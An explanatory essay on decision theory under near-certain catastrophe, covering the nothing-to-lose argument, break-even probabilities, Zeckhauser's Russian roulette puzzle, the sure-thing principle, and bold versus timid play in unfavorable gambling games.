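# Expected value when catastrophe is near-certain and the worst outcome cannot get worse

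## The argument that there is nothing left to lose

The nothing-to-lose argument is a case for taking a risk when disaster looks almost certain. If the worst is coming anyway, the reasoning goes, a dangerous gamble cannot make things worse, so even a small chance that it works is reason enough to try it. The economist William Silber (2021) finds this pattern among presidents, generals and dictators as well as ordinary people, and compares it to the Hail Mary, a long, desperate pass in American football.

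The argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, but it fits awkwardly there because it seems to justify bets that nobody would take in normal times. Either the argument is flawed, or the usual way of weighing risks stops working when catastrophe is near-certain.

The usual way is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For an option A whose outcomes o have probabilities P(o) and values U(o),

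EV(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

and the advice is to choose the option with the highest total. (Philosophers mostly say "expected utility"; the arithmetic is the same.) An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it therefore has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so take the umbrella.

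Adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option has the highest expected value. If 7 is added to each value, carrying the umbrella still comes out ahead, 12 to 11. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between the values can change the result. In the encyclopedia's second version, carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry with free hands 8. The outcomes are in the same order as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. To choose between the options, one therefore has to know both which outcome is worst and how much better the others are.

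A catastrophe here means the worst outcome in a given case, such as death, ruin or extinction, after which nothing more can be gained or lost. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models it as an "absorbing" state, which a process can enter but never leave. The floor is the lowest value an outcome can have. Shifting the whole scale changes nothing, so the floor can be set at 0 without implying that dying is neutral. The baseline is what happens if nobody takes the risky option.

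### From caution to boldness

A possible catastrophe is usually a reason to hold back. According to the asymmetric-downside argument, if one option risks a far larger loss than the other, we should choose the other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows how likely each outcome is. The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favors B.

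Sunstein doesn't think maximin is a good rule in general. Following John Rawls, he finds it most attractive when the chooser has no probabilities to go on, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. In his earlier article *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein points out that caution doesn't depend on maximin, because a worst case can be so bad that expected value alone justifies eliminating it, even if it is highly improbable.

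If option B in Gardiner's example also ended with either $50 or a bullet, both options would have the same worst case. Maximin would no longer separate them, and the $100 would make A the better choice. Sunstein accepts the general principle that when two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, we should choose the one with the better upside. But he also gives an example that shows how much this principle depends on what counts as "roughly equivalent". One option has a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5, and the other has a best case of 15 and a worst case of −6. The second option looks good if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of indifference, but not if it is a matter of life and death.

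The nothing-to-lose argument takes the reversal to its limit. Catastrophe is now the near-certain result of the baseline, and no longer just its worst case. The premises are:

1. The catastrophe is coming whatever we do.
2. Nothing is worse than the catastrophe.
3. The risky option adds some chance of escape.

The argument's conclusion is that we should take the risky option, however small its chance of success. Taken literally, the premises contradict each other, because the gamble can't prevent a catastrophe that will come whatever we do. People who make the argument mean that the catastrophe is coming, or almost certainly coming, unless the gamble works. On that reading, the argument looks valid. If the gamble fails, we reach the worst outcome, which is where we were heading anyway. Knowing the probabilities hardly seems necessary, because on almost any theory of choice, an option that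 never does worse and sometimes does better is the one to take.

The argument is weak because the word "catastrophe" covers different outcomes. A death tomorrow and a death in ten years are both deaths, but the premises give no reason to think them equally bad. No outcome is worse than an immediate catastrophe, but the baseline usually leads to a later one, which may be less bad.

### Freerolls and one-sided bets

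In poker, a freeroll is a situation in which a player can lose nothing and might win something. In *Freerolls and binds*, Duke and Sunstein (2020) apply the term to public policy choices where important information is missing. Someone who can lose nothing by choosing an option doesn't need to know how much she stands to gain from it.

If the three premises hold as stated, the gamble is a freeroll, a bet in which one can gain but not really lose. Sunstein calls the opposite case, in which one can lose but not really gain, a negative freeroll, and he places Rawls's case for maximin in that category. Duke and Sunstein also describe the near-freeroll, which has a small downside, and the faux freeroll, which has a significant downside that is not visible.

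Real freerolls exist, and sometimes the rules of a contest create them. Silber gives the example of a stock-market contest that the brokerage TD Ameritrade ran for college students. Each team began with $500,000 on paper, and the team with the highest profit after a month won the prize. In 2015 a team from Southeast Missouri State University, none of whose members knew anything about finance, beat 475 other entrants by turning its stake into $1.3 million. The captain explained that they had decided to be as risky as possible. This was the right strategy because a team that lost everything got the same as the team that came second, and a careful portfolio was unlikely to win.

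Some apparent freerolls do have a downside. In *The fallacy of the one-sided bet*, the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the error to framing a situation as no-lose, or as no-win, in a way that hides the tradeoffs. For example, a lottery player reasons that a dollar won't affect his life but a million would. Most players buy more than one ticket, though, and hundreds of dollars a year might well affect it. Another example is Pascal's wager, which argues that one might as well believe in God, since a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses nothing if not. This ignores the possibility of a God who sends everyone but atheists to hell.

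People also commit the fallacy when they are being cautious. When Gelman asks students how much money they would want in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death, they commonly refuse any sum. He then has to point out that they risk death when they cross the street to save a dollar. His claim is that people who reason this way see only half of the problem, not that they always choose badly.

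Gelman later used the term more widely. In *We should be open-minded, but not selectively open-minded* (2019), the one-sided bettor is someone who entertains a poorly supported hypothesis (beautiful parents have more daughters) without entertaining its opposite (they have more sons). The wider sense is useful for desperate gambles, because anyone who counts the chance that a gamble brings escape should also count the chance that it prevents an escape that would have happened anyway.

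### The break-even chance

A little algebra puts a price on the hidden costs. Let immediate catastrophe be worth 0. Let W be the value of the time left before the catastrophe under the baseline, and let S be the value of escape, including everything that comes after it. The baseline isn't quite hopeless: with probability b the catastrophe never arrives. The gamble brings escape with probability p, and if it fails the catastrophe comes at once. The expected values are then

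Baseline: bS + (1 − b)W

Gamble: pS + (1 − p) × 0 = pS

and the gamble is better when pS > bS + (1 − b)W. Dividing by S gives the break-even chance, the probability of success at which the gamble is exactly as good as the baseline:

p* = b + (1 − b)W/S

The b is the price of the lucky escape that the gambler gives up. The rest is the price of the time.

If W = 10, S = 100 and b = 1%, the baseline of leaving things alone is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the gamble needs a chance of success above 10.9% to be worth taking. A gamble with a 5% chance would multiply the probability of escape by five, but it is worth only 5, less than half the baseline. If W is 0 instead, the baseline is worth 1, any chance of success above 1% is enough, and the same 5% gamble is worth five times as much as the baseline.

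The ordinary cautious argument comes out of the same formula. All that has to change is b:

| Chance of escape under the baseline | Value of the time left | Value of the baseline | Most that a gamble could add | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 99.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 10.9 | 89.1 | 10.9% |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Expected value works in every row of the table. The same rule leads to caution when there is a lot to lose and boldness when there is little. The dispute is over how much there is to lose, which is the only difference between the bottom two rows.

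### Treating timing as irrelevant

People who make the nothing-to-lose argument say that the catastrophe is coming anyway, and reason as if its date made no difference. In the formula, this is the same as claiming that the next ten years are worthless, though they rarely say so. If catastrophe in ten years is no better than catastrophe today, and catastrophe today is worth 0, then W is 0.

There can still be much to lose when catastrophe is nearly certain, because it may take a long time to arrive. The hazard is the probability that the catastrophe strikes in a given period, if it has not struck before. With a hazard of 10% a year, the chance of getting through fifty years is about 0.5%, and the catastrophe strikes in the tenth year on average. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through five hundred years is about 0.7%, and the average wait is a hundred years. Catastrophe is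 nearly certain in both cases, but there is ten times as much to lose in the second.

Finance has its own version of the argument, called "gambling for resurrection". Limited liability protects the shareholders of a failing firm from the worst of its losses, so in theory they should want it to bet heavily with its creditors' money. Kirti (2018), in *When gambling for resurrection is too risky*, studied roughly the fifty largest US life insurers between 2005 and 2014 and found the opposite. Insurers hit hard by the financial crisis bought safer, lower-yielding bonds than those hit less hard, and they reduced their exposure to interest rates. Capital requirements alone can't explain this, because the pattern held among bonds with identical regulatory treatment. Kirti attributes it to franchise value, the value to a firm of staying in business, which is nearly the same concept as W.

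Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, report something similar for US banks in two periods of crisis. Distressed banks slowed their lending, issued equity and cut dividends. Kirti, however, cites several studies in which financial institutions took more risk after bad news. Most of the firms that avoided risk also did not face near-certain failure, so they may simply have had a lot left to protect. The floor in the theory applies only to shareholders, and creditors can keep losing money long after shareholders have lost everything.

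### Trading delay against avoidance

Once the time before a catastrophe has value, we can improve on a grim baseline either by avoiding the catastrophe or by delaying it. The numbers above show how long a delay must be to be worth as much as a given increase in the chance of avoidance.

Suppose that W = 10 stands for ten years worth 1 each. One more year before the catastrophe adds 1 in the 99% of cases where the catastrophe comes, so its expected value is 0.99. Raising the chance of escape by one percentage point replaces an outcome worth 10 with one worth 100 in one case out of a hundred, which adds 0.9. A year of delay is therefore worth about 1.1 percentage points of escape (0.99 / 0.9). Delaying the catastrophe by five years would be as good as raising the chance of escape from 1% to 6.5%.

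The rate is slightly lower for the gamble, because someone whose gamble fails gets none of the ten years. Each percentage point of success is therefore worth a full 1, and an extra year under the baseline raises the break-even chance by 0.99 percentage points, from 10.9% to 11.89%.

These rates depend heavily on S. If escape is worth only 20, a year of delay is worth 9.9 percentage points of the chance of escape, and the gamble needs better than even odds. If escape is worth 1,000, a year is worth a tenth of a point and the break-even chance is 1.99%. At a million, the break-even chance is 1.001%, and setting W to 0 does almost no harm unless the gamble adds almost nothing to the chance of escape. A person can therefore ignore the timing if the future after escape is worth far more than the time that is left, but that needs an argument.

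Discounting, which means giving less weight to a benefit or harm the later it comes, strengthens the case for delay. In Chen's model, this holds even for an agent that cannot avoid catastrophe, because catastrophe carries a fixed penalty and the agent does best by delaying it. In the worked example, discounting mainly reduces S, because most of the value of escape lies far off while the remaining ten years are close at hand. If S is a hundred years worth 1 each, and every year counts for 95% of the one before, the ten years still come to about 8, but the hundred years come to only about 19.9. The break-even chance therefore rises from 10.9% to 41%.

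## Russian roulette with several bullets

A player who loses at Russian roulette dies at once, however many bullets are in the gun. There is no time left to lose, so W is 0 in the break-even formula, and no choice can delay death. The game therefore isolates the question of how much a better chance of avoiding death is worth when death is the worst outcome and already likely.

The standard puzzle comes from the economist Richard Zeckhauser and appears in Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). A player must fire a six-chamber revolver at herself once, but can first pay to remove one bullet. Should she pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none? Kahneman and Tversky write that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet.

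In *Another Rationality Test*, the economist Steven Landsburg (2011) gives a harder version, which he credits to Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. He asks whether the player should pay more to remove both bullets from a gun with two, or one bullet from a gun with four. She has no heirs she cares about, so money is worth nothing to her once she is dead. Almost everybody says they would pay more to remove the two bullets, but by expected value she should pay the same for either.

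### The price of a bullet

Let death be worth 0 and let u(w) be the value of being alive with wealth w. With four bullets in the gun, the player survives two times in six. If she pays x to remove one, she survives three times in six, but x poorer. The most she should pay is the amount that makes the two prospects equally good:

(3/6)u(w − x) = (2/6)u(w), so u(w − x) = (2/3)u(w)

With two bullets in the gun, she survives four times in six, and if she pays y to remove both, she survives for certain:

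u(w − y) = (4/6)u(w) = (2/3)u(w)

As long as she prefers more money to less, x and y must be equal. If the gun holds one bullet and she pays z to remove it, then u(w − z) = (5/6)u(w), so she should give up only a sixth of the value of her life, rather than a third as before. Going from four bullets to three is therefore worth more than going from one to none, the opposite of the common answer to Zeckhauser's original question.

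Suppose the player has $600,000 in savings, being alive with all of it is worth 90, and every $10,000 she spends lowers that value by 1.

| Bullets, before and after | Chance of survival, before and after | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0 | 5/6 → 1 | $150,000 |
| 2 → 0 | 4/6 → 1 | $300,000 |
| 4 → 3 | 2/6 → 3/6 | $300,000 |
| 5 → 4 | 1/6 → 2/6 | $450,000 |
| 6 → 5 | 0 → 1/6 | everything she has |

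Only the proportional gain in the chance of survival matters. If a purchase raises that chance from q to q′, the most a person would pay is the x that satisfies u(w − x) = (q/q′)u(w). Going from 2/6 to 3/6 and going from 4/6 to 1 both multiply the chance by 1.5, so the person would pay up to the same amount for either.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Zeckhauser's roulette* takes this to an extreme with a gun that has a trillion chambers. Two are empty, one holds a bullet the player can pay to remove, and the rest hold bullets she can't. The commenter predicts two reactions. One is that the purchase hardly matters, because she will almost certainly die, and the other is that she may as well spend everything, because money will be no use to her once she is dead.

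Both reactions are wrong. The purchase raises her chance of survival from two in a trillion to three in a trillion, so the limit is still $300,000. She won't pay more because one of the two empty chambers might come up, in which case she would have lived anyway and is poorer for nothing. That chance is tiny, but it is twice the chance that the purchase saves her life. At $300,000 the two sides balance, because two chances of losing 30 offset one chance of gaining a life worth 60.

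The second reaction is the nothing-to-lose argument, which is sound only when every chamber is loaded. If all trillion chambers hold bullets, the player should pay everything she has to remove one. If one chamber is already empty, removing a bullet only doubles her chance of survival, and the most she should pay drops to $450,000. The price therefore differs between certain and near-certain death, even when nobody could tell the probabilities apart in practice.

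She should pay the same to remove one bullet as to remove two, even though two bullets carry twice the risk. When a commenter questioned this, Landsburg replied that the value of the money is also halved. A player who pays to remove one of four bullets still has an even chance of dying from one of the other three, and if she dies, she won't miss the money. In the example, removing one bullet adds 1/6 × 90 = 15 to her expected value, and removing two adds 30. Paying $300,000 lowers it by 30 if she is sure to live, but by only 15 if she has an even chance of living.

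The same result holds when only money is at stake. Suppose a contestant has a chance of winning $1,000 and can pay to improve it. If he owes the fee whether or not he wins, raising the chance from 1/3 to 1/2 is worth $167 and raising it from 2/3 to certainty is worth $333, as intuition suggests. If the fee comes out of the prize, so that losers pay nothing, both improvements are worth $333. Russian roulette is like the second case for a player with no heirs, because money he has spent is no loss to him if he dies.

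### An outcome that both options share

Landsburg also gives an argument for equal payment that needs almost no algebra. It goes through four situations, in each of which the player can buy something:

A. A six-chamber gun holds two bullets, and she can remove both.

B. A three-chamber gun holds one bullet, and she can remove it.

C. There is a 50% chance that her captors simply execute her. Otherwise she is in situation B.

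D. A six-chamber gun holds four bullets, and she can remove one.

In A and B she can eliminate a one-third chance of death, so she should pay the same in both. In C, if the captors execute her, it makes no difference what she agreed to pay, and if they don't, she is in the same position as in B. So she should pay the same in B and C. D is equivalent to C, because the three bullets she can't pay to remove kill her half the time, and the other half she faces three chambers with one removable bullet. If each step holds, she should pay the same in A and D.

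The step from B to C uses the sure-thing principle, which is that an outcome shared by both options should not affect the choice between them. The executed player is dead whether or not she agreed to pay, so the execution should not affect her decision. The same idea appears as the axiom of independence in von Neumann's derivation of expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this axiom beside transitivity, completeness, continuity and reduction. Landsburg calls independence the only axiom that is at all controversial.

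Jonathan Kariv, one of Landsburg's commenters, tried to reduce the argument to absurdity by supposing a 50% chance that the captors let the player go and a 50% chance that she is in situation B. By the same reasoning, he said, she should pay the same as in B. But this setup is equivalent to a six-chamber gun with one bullet, so removing one bullet out of one would be worth as much as removing two out of two, and removing the second of the two bullets would be worth nothing. Another commenter and Landsburg replied that being let go is not the same outcome in both cases, because a player who has paid goes free with less money than one who hasn't. This is also why a player would pay relatively little to remove the last bullet, since most of the time she would have lived to spend the money anyway.

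People also break the sure-thing principle when no lives are at stake. The best-known case is economist Maurice Allais's paradox, and Kahneman and Tversky use a version with modest sums. In the first choice, people can have 2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain 2,400. In the second choice, they can have a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and most take the chance of 2,500. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so under the sure-thing principle nobody's preference should change.

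The shared outcome is death in roulette and a prize in the first Allais choice, but people behave the same way in both. They give up extra money for an option that removes all risk, and they stop doing so when some risk will remain whatever they choose.

Kahneman and Tversky explain this with decision weights, which people use in place of probabilities when they evaluate a gamble. The weights change slowly in the middle of the probability range and abruptly at the ends, so going from a 5/6 chance of survival to certainty feels like a much larger step than going from 2/6 to 3/6. This is plausible as a description of what people do but much less attractive as advice, because someone with weights like these can prefer one gamble to a second and the second to a third, although the third is plainly better than the first. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge this, and they have to assume that people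 discard plainly inferior options before weighing the rest.

### Regret, and other reasons to pay for certainty

Landsburg admits he failed his own test. He mostly concludes that people don't always make good decisions and can learn from their failures. Others have defended the common answer as reasonable.

The post that opens *Zeckhauser's roulette* gives an argument based on blame. A player who gets shot after refusing to buy both of two bullets is a cheapskate who could have lived, while one who gets shot after refusing to buy one of four is mainly a victim. Someone who would rather die through another person's fault than through her own therefore has a reason to pay more in the two-bullet case.

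Such a preference is consistent with expected value. It only requires treating avoidable death as a separate outcome worth less than 0. If an avoidable death is worth −30, declining to pay for the removal of both bullets when two are loaded is worth (4/6) × 90 − (2/6) × 30 = 50, and the player should pay up to $400,000 to remove them instead of $300,000.

But the defence needs more than blame. Suppose the captors paint the one bullet for sale in the four-bullet gun red, so that everyone will know afterwards whether it killed her. If she declines, she has a one-in-six chance of an avoidable death, and her prospects are worth (2/6) × 90 − (1/6) × 30 = 25. If she buys, she survives half the time, so she should pay up to the point where her life is worth 50, which is again $400,000. The two prices are equal again, so blame makes them differ only if nobody can tell which bullet killed her.

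*Ignorance, Bliss, and Rationality Re-Redux* (2010), an earlier post on Landsburg's blog, shows the same feature of the Allais choices. A player labels the black balls and the white ball in an urn whose red balls are already labelled. If the red balls all carry a prize of a million dollars, a player who draws "YOU LOSE" knows that her own labelling is the cause. If the red balls all say "YOU LOSE" as well, she can't know, because she may have drawn a red one. Expected utility requires her to choose the same labels in both cases. Someone who hates to find out that she was at fault might reasonably choose different ones, though she would be giving something up to stay ignorant rather than to be safer.

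A more ambitious defence is to deny that a chance matters only for what it leads to. In *How valuable are chances?*, Stefansson and Bradley (2015) examine what they call Chance Neutrality, the thesis that once it is settled whether something is true, how likely it was should make no practical difference. On this view, two people who both get shot have done equally badly, even if one had a good chance of living and the other had none. They prove that this thesis, together with the principle that our beliefs should follow the known chances, implies expected utility's linear treatment of probability. They then argue that rationality does not require the linear treatment, and so does not require Chance Neutrality either. A player who cares about chances for their own sake may then treat the step to certain survival as special.

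This causes trouble when choices are spread over time. Suppose a player would pay $400,000 for the bullet in situation B but only $200,000 in situation C, and the price is $300,000. Before she knows whether the captors will execute her, she plans to refuse. If they spare her, she is in situation B and wants to buy. Because she can foresee this, she might pay a little beforehand to have someone hold her to her refusal, then pay again to get out of it after she is spared. She can reply that being spared changes her situation, because she can now make her survival certain. But then she must explain why she made a plan that she knew she would want to abandon in the only case where it mattered.

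Both defences split what looked like one outcome, death, into several. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss this "redefinition strategy" as a way of saving expected utility from the Allais paradox. It works, but if any difference in how a death came about can make it a different outcome, hardly any choice could count as a mistake. Blame seems a legitimate difference, since people care about it in ordinary life. It is harder to say whether merely having had a chance of survival matters to someone who is now dead.

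### When the money outlives the player

A third group of objectors reject the assumption that money is worthless to the dead, pointing out that people write wills. One commenter on Landsburg's post added that only a coldly rational person would not care how much of her money went to the captors.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, assume that a dollar is usually worth less to a person if she dies than if she lives, though not necessarily nothing. The more likely she is to die, the less she expects to miss a dollar, so the more money she will give up for a small improvement in her chances of survival. They call this the dead-anyway effect.

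A second effect works in the opposite direction. A person who bears a large risk alone has to pay for the whole reduction herself, and each dollar is harder to give up as she gets poorer. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of a community near a toxic waste dump, which might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death. An individual who faced that entire one-in-ten risk would hardly spend that much. In their calculations, either effect can be larger. If a risk falls by a tenth, people would pay the most in total when a few of them bear all of it, but if it falls by a quarter, they would pay the most when everyone shares it.

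This matters for public spending because economists commonly measure the benefit of a safety program by what the people at risk would pay for it. Money is nearly worthless to a person who will probably die, but a government spends the money of taxpayers, most of whom will live and have other uses for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew who would be at risk. They conclude that people would agree to multiply each person's willingness to pay by the expected value to her of an extra dollar, which would remove the dead-anyway effect.

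The player with one bullet would pay $150,000 for an extra one-sixth chance of life, or $900,000 per life saved. The player with four bullets would pay $300,000 for the same one-sixth, or $1.8 million per life. Even after paying, she has only an even chance of living to miss the money, so the correction halves her figure to $900,000, and a treasury should value the two purchases equally. Pratt and Zeckhauser find that, if everyone is equally wealthy, public money should buy the same reduction in risk per dollar at every level of risk, which also saves the most lives. A desperate person's willingness to pay anything is a good guide to how she should spend her own savings, but a poor guide to how much others should spend on her.

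*Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) shows that the effect depends on what a person can do with her money. It compares people with and without heirs, and with and without access to insurance. Someone with no heirs and no insurance behaves as Pratt and Zeckhauser predict. If she can buy a fair annuity, which pays out only if she survives, she will still pay more for safety at higher risk, but for a different reason. The annuity pools her money with that of people who die, so survivors get more when deaths are common. She will therefore be richer if she lives, and can spend more on safety.

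The result can reverse for someone with heirs. Much of a working parent's wealth is her future earnings, which are lost if she dies. Without life insurance to replace them, a dollar may be worth more to her family after her death than while she lives. A higher risk of death then makes her hold on to her money. Breyer and Felder call this the constrained-bequest effect.

The common answer to Zeckhauser's original question, that a player should pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, is right if money is worth more to her heirs when she dies than to her when she lives. Suppose that, before any payment, being alive is worth 90 more than being dead, and that $10,000 is worth 1 to the player if she lives and 2 to her children if she dies. She should pay up to $150,000 to remove the only bullet, since she is then certain to live. She should pay only up to $100,000 to remove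 one of four, because half the time she dies anyway and the money comes out of her children's inheritance. If a dollar is worth the same in life and death, each of these purchases is worth $150,000, while removing both of two bullets is worth $300,000.

So a parent who would pay more for the last bullet may be following expected value. The evidence on which effect dominates in practice is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges in which people usually bid more when the initial risk was smaller. They also cite a panel study by Breyer and Grabka, which found that risk measures such as age and recent hospital stays had no significant effect on the value of money. The first result fits both the constrained-bequest effect and the ordinary attraction to certainty.

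### If death is infinitely bad

All of these calculations treat death as only finitely worse than life. Some people object that no sum of money could compensate them for dying, and conclude that death is infinitely bad. But then expected value no longer helps us choose between guns, because any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity. A gun with four bullets has the same expected value as a gun with three, or one with a single bullet and a trillion chambers, although anyone who wants to live would prefer the gun least likely to kill them.

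If death is worth minus infinity, so is every option that carries any chance of death. This includes playing with an empty gun, since the player may still be hit by a car on the way home. The theory therefore can't rank any of the options. If an empty gun did reduce the probability of death to exactly zero, removing the last bullet would be worth any price and removing one of four would be worth nothing, which is an extreme form of the common intuition.

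Rendall (2017) makes the same point about climate policy in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that a small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, and some readers took him to mean that the loss might be infinite. Rendall replies that an infinite loss would offer no practical guidance. High emissions could lead to catastrophe, but so could cutting them, if the cuts caused a worldwide depression, militarist governments came to power and a nuclear war followed. That sequence is far-fetched, but any nonzero chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, however unlikely the loss is. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant a loss that is enormous but finite. In that case the probabilities matter, and they favor cutting emissions.

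The axiom of continuity rules out infinite values. It requires that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Gelman's students accept a gamble of this kind whenever they cross the street to save a dollar. Death may be very bad for them, but it isn't infinitely bad on the scale they use to make decisions. A player with only $200,000 should spend all of it to remove one bullet out of four, because removing the bullet is worth more to her than the money she has. Her willingness to spend all her savings doesn't show that death is infinitely bad for her.

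One could still treat death as infinitely bad but compare the probabilities of death directly, using money only to break ties. Under this rule, the player would prefer three bullets to four. But she would also have to give up everything she owns to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, and she could never cross a road except for her own safety.

Maximin, which considers only the worst case, has a similar problem even when death is finitely bad. The worst case is death whether the gun holds three bullets or four, so maximin ranks the two equally. Breaking the tie by the best case, as seemed sensible in Gardiner's example once both options could end with a bullet, gives an even worse result. The best case is surviving without having paid, so by this rule the player should refuse to spend even a cent on removing one bullet of four. Yet if the gun holds two bullets and she can pay to remove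 both, under maximin she should pay any price that leaves her life better than death. She can't justify using maximin by saying that the odds are unknown, because she can count the chambers.

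## A gambler facing certain ruin

A gambler short of money has more choice than a Russian roulette player, who can do nothing to postpone the shot. The size of her bets affects both her chance of getting out of trouble and how long she lasts if she doesn't. When the odds are against her, the bets most likely to get her out of trouble also end the game soonest.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965, reissued 2014), begin with someone at a casino who has $1,000 and desperately needs $10,000 by morning. Anything less is worth nothing to her, so going home with $1,000 is as bad as going home with nothing. Dubins and Savage conclude that she must gamble and that the only question is how, even though most people have learned that gambling is foolish, especially for those who can't afford to lose.

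In the game of red and black, named after the roulette bets, a gambler stakes any amount up to all she has. She wins the same amount with probability p and loses her stake with probability q = 1 − p. In a real casino, p is below one half.

### Bold play

Under bold play, the gambler always stakes everything she has or just enough to reach her target, whichever is smaller. Dubins and Savage proved that when p, her chance of winning each bet, is one half or less, no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target. The theorem assumes that she stops only when she reaches the target or goes broke, and that she can stake any amount she has. With p = 0.45, bold play turns $1,000 into $10,000 about 6.8% of the time, while betting $1 at a time succeeds about once in 10^784 attempts.

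The reason is that an unfair game charges a toll. With p = 0.45, the gambler loses an average of 10 cents for every dollar she stakes, however she arranges her bets. Suppose she starts with $8 and aims for $16. She finishes with either $16 or nothing, so her average final holding is $16 times her chance of success. It must also equal her original $8 minus the toll. If T is the total amount she stakes on average over the whole game, then

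16 × P(success) = 8 − 0.1 × T

Bold play stakes all $8 on a single bet, so T = 8 and the chance of success is 7.2/16 = 45%. Any strategy that stakes more money in total loses more on average and succeeds less often.

To prove the theorem, it is enough to check that the gambler can't gain by making one different bet and then returning to bold play. This is the approach in Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online probability text. If V(x) is the chance of success from a fortune x, a strategy is optimal when, for every bet y that she could make,

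pV(x + y) + qV(x − y) ≤ V(x)

For example, suppose the gambler with $8 stakes only $4 and then plays boldly. She would succeed 69.75% of the time with $12 and 20.25% of the time with $4. Her overall chance is 0.45 × 69.75% + 0.55 × 20.25%, or about 42.5%, which is lower than 45%.

Bold play isn't always the only optimal strategy, so a gambler can sometimes make the game last a little longer without lowering her chance of success. Under bold play, a gambler with $10 stakes $6. She could instead stake $2 and keep playing, trying to reach $16 before she falls back to $8. If she falls back to $8, she stakes it all. Either way she succeeds about 56.1% of the time, but the average game lasts 2.2 bets with the smaller first stake, compared with 1.8 under bold play.

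The theorem can fail if the casino limits the size of bets. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why with an example, here scaled to a target of $16 and a limit of $5. A gambler with $7.90 who stakes the full $5 and loses has $2.90 left. Three wins in a row would then take her to $5.80, $10.80 and $15.80, just short of the target. If she stakes $4.90 instead, a loss leaves her with $3, and three wins take her to $6, $11 and $16. When wins are rare enough, avoiding the need for a fourth win matters more than anything else, so the smaller bet is better.

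Bold play isn't always optimal for a desperate gambler either. In *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005) consider a Mr. G, who has $20,000 and owes $100,000 to a loan shark who will kill him at dawn unless he repays in full. Every bet he places also increases his debt by a fixed percentage. Bold play is still optimal for even-money bets. But for unfavorable bets that pay two to one, it is not optimal when each bet raises the debt by more than 50% but less than 200%, even though the growing debt seems to be a reason to hurry.

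### Minimum bets

Now suppose the gambler has no target and just wants to keep playing. In *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (1972 report, 1974 journal article), Sheldon Ross proved that when p is below one half, timid play, or always betting the minimum, gives the longest expected playing time. His theorem assumes that the gambler bets in whole dollars and plays until she is broke, so ruin is certain and her betting strategy can affect only when it happens.

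Ross's formula for the average number of $1 bets is i/(1 − 2p), where i is the starting fortune. For $8 and p = 0.45, it gives 80 bets. The gambler loses an average of 10 cents per dollar staked and will eventually lose all $8, so she stakes an average of $80 before she is broke. Somebody who bets everything each time also stakes $80 on average, but plays fewer than two games on average. Betting $1 at a time gets the most games out of the $80.

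If the gambler also stops when she reaches $16, timid play lasts 53 games on average, and it is still the longest game available to her. The mathematician Kyle Siegrist, in an article also called *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the formulas for a starting fortune x and a target a:

Chance of success: f = ((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

Average number of games: (x − a × f) / (q − p)

Here q/p is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The chance of success is 1/(1.22^8 + 1), or about 16.7%, and the average number of games is (8 − 16 × 0.167)/0.1, or about 53. The same formulas apply to larger fixed bets if the dollar amounts are divided by the bet size.

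| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $16 | Average number of games | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (timid play) | 16.7% | 53.2 | $53.20 |
| $2 | 30.9% | 15.2 | $30.50 |
| $4 | 40.1% | 4.0 | $15.80 |
| $8 (bold play) | 45% | 1 | $8 |

Each row of the table gives a better chance of avoiding ruin than the row above it, but a shorter game. Ross shows that when the odds are unfavorable, timid play, at one extreme, gives the lowest chance of reaching a target, while bold play, at the other, gives the shortest expected game of any strategy that never stakes more than it needs.

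The conflict comes from the unfavorable odds. If p is exactly one half, her bets lose nothing on average. She reaches $16 half the time whatever she does, so she may as well make $1 bets, which give her 64 games on average. If p is 0.55, every dollar she stakes earns her money on average. Timid play then succeeds 83% of the time and lasts an average of 53 games, while bold play succeeds 55% of the time and lasts one. With favorable odds, timid play is therefore better both for reaching the target and for prolonging the game.

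### The value of a game

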